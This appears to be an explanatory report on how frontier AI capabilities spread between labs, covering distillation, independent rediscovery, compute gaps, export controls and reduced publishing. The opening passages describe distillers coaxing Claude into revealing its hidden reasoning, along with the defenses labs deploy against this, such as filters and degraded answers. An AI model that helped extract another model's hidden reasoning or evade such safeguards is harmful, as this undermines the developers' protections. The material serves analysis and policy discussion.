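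Distillers found ways to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic announced stronger protections, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that they cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Zhou reports that one of them, called preserved thinking, stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation. Developers sometimes do that for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long exchange. Another is a set of automatic filters that wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). That could still mean hundreds of mistakes per million legitimate requests, and Anthropic may charge for blocked requests.

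Limits on accounts burden particular groups. Distillers often got in through programs for students, security researchers and start-ups, so Anthropic now checks these applicants more carefully. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, which an eager new customer might also do.

The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced related hidden limits on work toward competing models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions that users could not see.

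Finally, a lab can keep its best model off the market. This is the surest protection against distillation, but it also keeps paying customers from using the model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, not to prevent copying. The restriction evidently did not keep that ability rare for long. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab found five months later that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic says Zhipu had distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models.

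### Can a follower do without the insight?

A follower can often match a frontier lab's results on a fixed set of skills without knowing how the lab achieved them. The s1 paper did this in mathematics by training a model on step-by-step solutions written by Gemini. These solutions gave the model examples of good reasoning, but they contained no information about how Google had trained Gemini to produce it.

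Distillation can work better than the original method. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The version trained to imitate R1 scored 72.6%. DeepSeek understood reinforcement learning, since it had used it to build R1, but imitation still worked better for the smaller model. A company that distills may therefore also know how to train a model without distillation.

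Imitation works less well when a model has to take many steps in a changing environment, such as when repairing a large program. The teacher's answers mostly show what to do after the teacher's own earlier steps. If the student makes a mistake the teacher didn't, it may face a situation that none of its examples cover. Because learning to recover takes practice, Epoch AI, drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning. They would have to build the practice environments and learn to run the training, which is much of the insight they are trying to copy.

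But distillation can make that training easier. A model trained with DeepSeek's algorithm learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts fail. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, only about 1.6% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If distillation raises its success rate to 20%, about 97% of the groups will. If a follower already knows the method, its model can then learn from problems that were previously too hard, and may eventually do better on them than its teacher.

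Some of the traffic Anthropic described fits this combined approach better than simple copying. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Distillers also use frontier models to write tens of thousands of new practice tasks. In both cases the follower runs the training method itself but gets an expensive input from someone else's product.

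The timing of Kimi K3 also limits how much copying can explain. The three US agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 in July, so the data probably went into the last stages of training. The data may have improved K3 considerably, but Moonshot must already have had a very large model and the skill to train it.

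Anthropic's October defenses offer a test of how much the Chinese labs depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, their next models should improve more slowly, especially at coding and tool use. The test is imperfect because the labs can switch to other companies' models and still have the answers they already collected.

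## Independent rediscovery

A lab can also come up with a rival's method on its own, and the more often this happens, the less labs gain from secrecy. Meta's researchers and the blogger kaiokendev seem to have independently found that scaling down word positions lets a model handle longer texts. Within two days of each other, DeepSeek and Moonshot described very similar ways to train a reasoning model.

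### Are inventions inevitable?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. At least six men, for example, claimed to have invented the electric railroad. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once the preconditions for an invention exist, it no longer depends on any one inventor.

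Robert Merton, another American sociologist, went further in the 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. A "multiple" is a discovery that several people make independently, and a "singleton" is one that only one person makes. Merton argued that multiples, usually seen as odd coincidences, are the normal pattern, and that most singletons would have become multiples if one person hadn't published first. Once someone publishes, the other people working on the problem drop it, and their unfinished work leaves no record. Some of the evidence comes from the private papers of Henry Cavendish and Carl Friedrich Gauss, which contained unpublished results that other people later discovered independently.

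Scientists' own reports partly support Merton. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. Of these, 46% believed someone else had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% said at least three times. But Merton's claim is hard to disprove, since a discovery with only one known discoverer can always count as one that someone else was about to make.

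Merton's own data suggest a more moderate view. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton found a similar pattern in a larger collection, and that it matched a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen at random. In a Poisson distribution with an average of m discoverers per idea, the ratio of triples to doubles is m/3, so Merton's counts give an m of about 0.85. About 21% of ideas would then have two or more discoverers, 36% would have one, and 43% would have none in the period, so singletons would be more common than multiples. However, the distribution predicts only 11 ideas with four discoverers, compared with the 17 Merton and Barber found. Historians also surely miss many people who came second.

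### When two discoveries are not the same

Critics of these lists say that many of the discoveries were not the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that a general name such as "steamboat" can cover quite different inventions. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people with a claim to discovering the conservation of energy, and found that they often said different things. Even the two astronomers who correctly predicted where to find Neptune in 1846 calculated different orbits for it, which happened to coincide that year.

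Some rediscoveries were not fully independent. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection without taking it from the other, but both had first read Thomas Malthus's book on population.

Research on nuclear reactors during the Second World War is a better test, because secrecy kept the teams apart. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently worked out the four-factor formula, which multiplies four numbers to show whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. All six started from the same prewar physics. Their versions differed in notation and assumptions, and according to Kelly, only two teams made the formula part of their experimental work, while the other four treated it as mere theory.

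### Why AI labs should have the same ideas

AI labs have even more in common than those physicists did. Their researchers read the same preprints, often within days, and try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, so they notice the same failures. Most labs use similar chips, which favor methods that consist mainly of large matrix multiplications.

Labs also face the same decisions as their computing power grows, such as how to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Some methods only begin to work at a certain scale. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, failed on its smaller models, so a lab was more likely to succeed with the method once its models were big enough. Competitors that buy chips at a similar pace are likely to reach such points at around the same time.

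### DeepMind's scaling rule

A good candidate for rediscovery is DeepMind's finding that labs were making their models too big. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published it in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Training compute is roughly:

C = 6 × N × D

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, advised spending most of any extra compute on parameters. With ten times the compute, a lab would make its model about 5.5 times as big and use only about 1.8 times as much training text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This means roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

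DeepMind tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

Another lab could have discovered without a new idea that, for a given amount of computation, it was better to train smaller models on more data than OpenAI had recommended. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments to a model as a run goes on. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" argues that OpenAI went wrong by reducing the adjustments on the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they should have. A lab about to spend millions of dollars on a model had good reason to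 repeat OpenAI's experiment with small models, and might have noticed the problem.

Buck Shlegeris writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it, but gives no source. Even if he is right, the three labs did not necessarily discover it separately. Kaplan left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, so the two companies may have shared the discovery or at least the work that led to it. Someone at DeepMind could also have told them.

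Other leading developers apparently did not know the rule or did not follow it. Google, which had the same parent company as DeepMind, announced PaLM within a week of DeepMind's paper. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter. If Shlegeris is right, OpenAI and Anthropic learned little from the paper, but it was useful to many others. Meta's LLaMA paper discusses the rule and describes training on even more text than it recommends, so that the finished models would be cheaper to run.

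### Checkable rewards at Ai2

Two months before DeepSeek released R1, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, published a very similar method. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Nathan Lambert and colleagues described further training for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The tasks in the last stage included mathematics problems and instructions with checkable requirements, such as how many paragraphs to write. A program checked each answer and gave the model 10 points if it was correct and none if it was wrong. Lambert's team called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name many researchers now use.

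The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. R1-Zero improved far more on AIME. DeepSeek used a much larger model and trained it long enough that it learned to correct itself. Ai2 and DeepSeek had both thought of rewarding correct answers, but only DeepSeek had a recipe that produced a model close to o1. As with the four-factor formula, the two would appear as the same discovery in a list, although their consequences were very different.

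Ai2's work also was not fully independent of earlier work. Lambert and colleagues presented it as a simpler form of existing methods, including STaR. They published ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1-preview, though a project of this size had probably begun before the announcement.

### How long would GPT-3 have stayed unique?

Lists of independent discoveries leave out cases where others read the published result before they could rediscover it. These cases matter most to a lab deciding whether to publish. For Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken about six months (90% interval 1 to 18 months) to discover either the laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities. Cottier thought independent discovery played little part in how GPT-3-like models actually spread, because competitors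 could read OpenAI's papers before making the discoveries themselves.

Another lab might have needed more than six months to develop a model like GPT-3 independently. DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind had read that paper. Without it, DeepMind would have had less reason to think that such a large model was worth building. The scaling laws would have been easier to rediscover, because a lab can find them with small models.

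A simple model shows what an estimate like this means for a secret. Suppose that other labs discover an idea at random times, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is:

P(none) = e^(−λt)

The average wait for the first rediscovery is 1/λ years, so an average wait of six months means a rate of two a year. The chance that nobody else finds the idea within a year is then e⁻², or about 14%. At this rate, the chance of a rediscovery within 18 months is 95% in this model, which matches the top of Cottier's interval. If the average wait were 18 months, the chance that nobody else finds the idea within a year would be 51%.

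The rate depends on how many labs can find the idea. If eight labs would each find it once every four years on average, together they would make two discoveries a year on average. The table shows the rate for fewer labs.

| Other capable labs | Discoveries per year | Average wait for the first | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 months | 14% | 2% |
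| 4 | 1 | 1 year | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 years | 78% | 61% |

An idea that only two other labs could test is much safer from rediscovery than one that anybody with a few GPUs could try. An idea that most researchers consider unpromising is also safer, since few labs will be looking for it.

### From the first rediscovery to the last

A lab that rediscovers a method may also keep it secret, leaving the other labs to find it themselves. If eight labs work separately at the rate above, the first would find it after six months on average, the fourth after about two and a half years, and the last after almost eleven years.

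Real labs are less isolated than this, so ideas spread faster. A second lab that has a method may publish it, release a product or lose an employee to a third lab. But even with an open paper, a method takes longer to spread widely than to succeed for the first time. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, came out 23 months after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI also tried but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

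The model's other weakness is that it treats labs' discoveries as unrelated. If an idea works only above a certain scale, no lab will find it before reaching that scale, and several may find it soon afterward. The average rate could still be two a year, but the risk to a lab's secret would be low at first and then rise sharply.

### What happens when AI does the research

AI systems now do a good part of the work that leads to new methods. OpenAI measured this in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). Between March and October, its agents' unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents may have improved less than these figures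 suggest.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

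Neither figure shows how much faster a lab makes discoveries. The closest evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a summary by Globaia, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

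Suppose, as a rough illustration, that every lab now finds ideas 1.9 times as fast. The rate in the example rises from 2 to 3.8 a year, the average wait falls to just over three months, and the chance of keeping an idea secret for a year falls from 14% to 2%. But labs also make as much progress in three months as they used to make in six, so the first lab's lead is worth about the same. If only the leading lab speeds up, its competitors still need six months on average, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in more than 11 months. Automation therefore reduces the value of secrets only if it helps followers more than it helps the leader.

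The agents' effect on rediscovery depends a lot on whether they supply ideas or only carry them out. OpenAI's interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents at different labs learned from much the same public text, they may tend to suggest the same experiments, which would make rediscovery more common, but none of these measurements tests that.

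Anthropic doesn't seem to assume that its competitors already know everything it knows. It had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". This is weak evidence of how original the findings are, because a company loses little by being too cautious about what it lets others publish.

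## Why free ideas are worth less without compute

A lab that knows how a method works still needs the chips to use it. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's design and training settings in detail. As far as Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities could tell, only AI companies with more than $10 million built similar models over the next two years, some of them working with universities or state bodies.

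### Copying GPT-3

Cottier's nine case studies for Rethink Priorities covered GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind's Gopher surpassed GPT-3 after seven months, while Meta took 23 months to produce a replica, OPT-175B. The replica was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta shared its weights with researchers who applied for them.

| Estimate | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
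|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost estimates are rough, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million for GPT-3's total. Meta paid less partly because it had newer chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used. Free software and published advice had also made the work easier by 2022.

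Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text for GPT-3. Knowing all of GPT-3's training settings saved a follower only roughly 8% of the compute it needed.

A more skilled team could have managed with less money. A developer with a total computing budget of $2 million would have needed engineers and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With $10 million, it could have afforded more failed attempts, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

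EleutherAI, the volunteer group that spread rotary position embedding, had skill but little money. A Google program gave it free use of TPU chips, but not enough to train a model like GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave then donated computing time, which EleutherAI used to train a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

Google and DeepMind lacked only the conviction that such a model was worth building. Once OpenAI's results convinced them, they could start, so the same free information was worth much more to them than to EleutherAI.

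### Ideas that work better at scale

Some ideas also save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that predates it. They trained small versions of both, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how fast their errors fell as training compute increased.

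There is a minimum error that no amount of training can remove. Above that minimum, each network's error roughly follows a power law:

error = A × C^(−a)

C is training compute, and A and a are constants for each design. A larger a means that error falls faster. If the LSTM's exponent is a and the transformer's is b, the compute-efficiency gain from switching to the transformer is proportional to:

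C^(1 − a/b)

C is the compute the LSTM would need. The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents a and b are equal, and grows with C if b is larger. For example, if a/b is 0.7, the gain doubles each time C grows tenfold.

In the experiment, the transformer's error did fall faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extending the trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. For 2023 levels, they combined three factors:

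- Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer: 352
- Following DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and training text: 3.7
- All the improvements that help equally at every scale: 2.6

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. The gains from the transformer and DeepMind's rule grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be about 20-fold, so a researcher with a few chips could read the same papers as Google and get less than a hundredth of the benefit.

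However, the 2023 estimate is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI criticized the study for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If the gain grew as C^0.25 instead of C^0.3 over that range, the estimate would be nearly halved. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with more tuning. The finding that transformers gain more from scale is more certain than the exact number, because an earlier study of speech models also found it.

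Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes a broader test of small models. The test combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes only 3.7-fold. The podcast's explanation is that model design research mainly made much bigger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. This is of little use to a lab that can't afford a bigger run.

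At the University of Chicago, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separated improvements that help at any scale from "compute-dependent" ones, which help large models far more than small ones. They tested three of the improvements that help at any scale:

- rotary position embedding
- layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range
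- FlashAttention, which computes attention with less use of the chip's slower memory

Together these gave a 3.5-fold gain in a model with about 165 million parameters. The team classed the transformer as compute-dependent and used the 2017 translation results to estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) suggests that compute-dependent ideas may account for about 99% of the total gains.

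Some ideas, such as multi-query attention, become useful only later. A transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, and while generating text, it has to keep each one's keys and values in memory. Multi-query attention makes all the calculations share one set of keys and values. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. It became important as models grew, and Google used it in PaLM.

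Sanderson and colleagues at Chicago classify mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, but this is debatable. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it gives the same twofold gain at every scale, and Meta's researchers found in 2021 that its advantage shrank as models grew. The Chicago experiments were too small to settle the question. They showed that some compute-dependent ideas hurt small models, but the figures for large gains come from other researchers' papers.

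### Paying for experiments

A lab that copies a published method still has to find out whether it works with the lab's own data, chips and software. Meta had OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, yet its total computing bill for OPT-175B was about 3.5 times the cost of the final run, compared with about four times for GPT-3. Copying made Meta's project cheaper, but experiments took nearly as large a share of its computing budget as they had of OpenAI's.

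According to Epoch AI, AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study other companies' papers and open-weight models.

One reason is that the gains from different ideas overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately, and multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM. Together, the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A lab therefore can't work out the best design by combining the gains reported in different papers.

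Small experiments can also give the wrong answer, as DeepSeek's did with reinforcement learning. A lab with plenty of chips can test an idea at several sizes and see whether the benefit grows, while a lab with few may have to rely on the smallest test.

People disagree about how large these tests need to be. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few training runs approach the size of the largest. Josephson replies that leading labs' "small" experiments can use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips. That is a tiny part of a frontier lab's computing power but more than most independent researchers can get.

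After the experiments, the lab still has to train a new model, because a new architecture usually can't be added to a finished one. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for the training run, and the leader can use that time to move further ahead. Some methods can be applied to a finished model, including the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1.

### What a tenfold gap means

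Better methods and cheaper chips help small developers catch up with old models, but they also help the largest developers build better new ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the *access effect* and the *performance effect*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford it, and anyone who still spent $1,000 could train a better classifier.

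Their model can be written as:

p = fₜ(i)

Here i is the money spent on computing, p is the performance it buys, and fₜ describes the methods and chips available at time t. As the methods and chips improve, reaching a given performance costs less, and the same spending buys higher performance.

Suppose a leading lab trains its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP each year, and a following lab uses 10²⁵. Both get every new method immediately and for free. Suppose these methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year, which is close to the estimated halving every eight months. The table shows how much compute each year's model would have needed with year 0 methods.

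| Year | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁶ |

The follower reaches the leader's original level after about 2.1 years. By then the leader has also improved and is still ten times ahead. If the follower also got each method a year late, its lag would grow to 3.1 years. In this example, about two-thirds of that lag comes from having less compute and the rest from getting methods late.

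The lag is shorter if budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If both labs' compute grew at that rate, the follower would reach the leader's earlier level in about 11 months but would still have only a tenth of the leader's compute.

All this assumes that a method helps both labs equally. If a scale-dependent improvement multiplies the follower's effective compute by three and the leader's by six, a tenfold gap in compute becomes a twentyfold gap in effective compute. Publishing such an idea could leave followers further behind, even though their own models would get better.

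Followers can catch up completely when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them. Similarly, once the leader scores close to 100% on an AI benchmark, followers' scores approach its own, even if the leader's model is still much better at other work.

### Whether followers can make up for it

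Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that labs so far behind on compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall with better methods. To close the gap, they would need something that helps them much more than it helps the leaders, and Epoch considered three possibilities.

Followers could invent better methods faster, but the leading labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Followers could also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, especially from open-weight models. A third option is to distill the leaders' models. Epoch thinks this helps followers most, but probably reduces the compute they need by less than a factor of ten.

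Epoch AI does not rule out a follower catching up, because the evidence is limited and a large breakthrough could make it possible. Efficiency gains also multiply. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of three and its own methods cut it by a further factor of two, a tenfold compute gap would effectively shrink to less than twofold. Whether followers stay behind therefore depends partly on how quickly the leaders adopt their best ideas. DeepSeek has published many of its ideas, so its American competitors can use them too.

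The opposing argument is that a shortage of chips makes labs more efficient. A lab that can't buy more computing power has a strong reason to use less of it. It also loses less if a risky experiment fails, whereas a leading lab planning an enormous training run may prefer a method it knows will work.

DeepSeek is the main example. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says the company trained V3 on just 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and attributes the low cost to designing software and hardware together. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. V3 performed as well as or better than Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as many GPU-hours to train on better chips.

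This comparison shows that DeepSeek was much more efficient than Meta, but not that a shortage of chips was the reason. The two companies used different training data, and DeepSeek's V3 came out five months after Meta's model. Much of the difference came from mixture-of-experts, which Google had developed with plenty of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have been more efficient than Meta, but they don't publish the figures needed to check.

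*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides better evidence that invention can take little compute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the original paper on each one. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half could also have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total.

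Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries. But the compute count covers only the experiments in the original papers. It leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at large scale, and anything closed labs kept secret. The median compute used for an innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, almost a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

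Barnett's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right. Google needed only eight chips to show that the transformer worked for translation, but a developer needed thousands to get most of its benefit. A country with few chips could therefore produce many good ideas and still have weaker models.

### The view from Chinese labs

In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. At the time, his hedge fund paid for all of DeepSeek's work. Sanderson and colleagues quote the interview, which appears in translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

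In 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time, and the press obtained what appear to be minutes of a meeting with them. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang, the founder, attributed all the differences between Chinese and American AI, including those in talent, to computing power. DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

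Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify the posts about the meeting either, but their sources said DeepSeek had paused its next funding round partly because the posts frustrated Liang. If the minutes are genuine, Liang had a reason to stress the chip shortage, because he was talking to people whose money could buy more chips.

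The figures are at least plausible. The simple model above gives a lag of about 14 months for a follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute, assuming methods and budgets grow at the same rates as before. The match could be luck, because those rates are uncertain and the model ignores distillation.

Liang apparently thought exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation from the same unconfirmed meeting. He also thought Chinese labs might have a lasting cost advantage, because American labs had less need to economize. But he named another shortage, of carefully labeled training data, and said about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it.

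Other Chinese AI leaders have been similarly cautious in public. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covered a January 2026 summit in Beijing held by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, where Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger, and that Chinese companies must concentrate their resources on current projects. According to Egypt Independent, Lin said they were "relatively stretched thin", while American labs put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research.

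### Export controls

US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips (the Blackwell and Rubin series) and the equipment to make comparable ones. The controls limit experiments as well as training, because a company that runs a reasoning model for many users has fewer chips left for research.

The controls don't block all sales. Large Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying restricted Nvidia B300 chips without intermediaries, according to a June 2026 report listed in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Companies can also rent chips abroad, though the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access may make this harder. Chinese suppliers are improving too. According to DeepSeek's purported minutes, Huawei's newest large AI system is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, but Huawei can't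 make enough of it.

Researchers disagree about whether controls also slow the discovery of new methods. Barnett expects little effect because so many innovations began with small experiments. Josephson expects a larger effect because the most valuable ideas need large experiments. Barnett counts all innovations equally, while Josephson gives most weight to the few that saved the most compute. If a few ideas produce most of the gains, controls could slow a country's progress considerably even if its researchers publish as many new methods as before.

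It is hard to say how much of the compute gap the controls have caused, because American companies also have far more money to spend. According to the minutes, the most advanced Chinese models use tens of billions of parameters for each token, while the largest AI models use about 800 billion. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing. So some of the gap would probably remain if the controls were lifted.

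## How much less the leading labs now publish

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's size, design and training settings well enough for Meta to copy the model. In 2023 OpenAI published a GPT-4 report of about 100 pages that did not even give the number of parameters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still publish a lot of research, but they leave out most of what a competitor would need to build a model like their best ones.

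### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. At first it only delayed publication. Rethink Priorities estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out four months later than it could have, but it still described the model in full.

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though safety would matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in its early years.

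The GPT-4 Technical Report explained how OpenAI had predicted the model's final error from much smaller training runs, and it covered the model's risks at length. But it did not disclose whether GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts, as leaks soon claimed. OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025, including the number of layers and experts, though anyone who downloaded the weights could have found those numbers. It wrote little about the models' reinforcement learning except that it resembled the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model.

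Anthropic has held back research that makes AI more capable from early on. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reported that Anthropic was still committed to publishing all its safety research but was holding back findings on capabilities "for competitive purposes". Both reasons lead to the same policy, so outsiders can't tell how much each one matters.

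### Google DeepMind's embargo

Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published its 2021 paper on Gopher about nine months earlier. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made such delays a policy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says that the company could hold back some papers for six months and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

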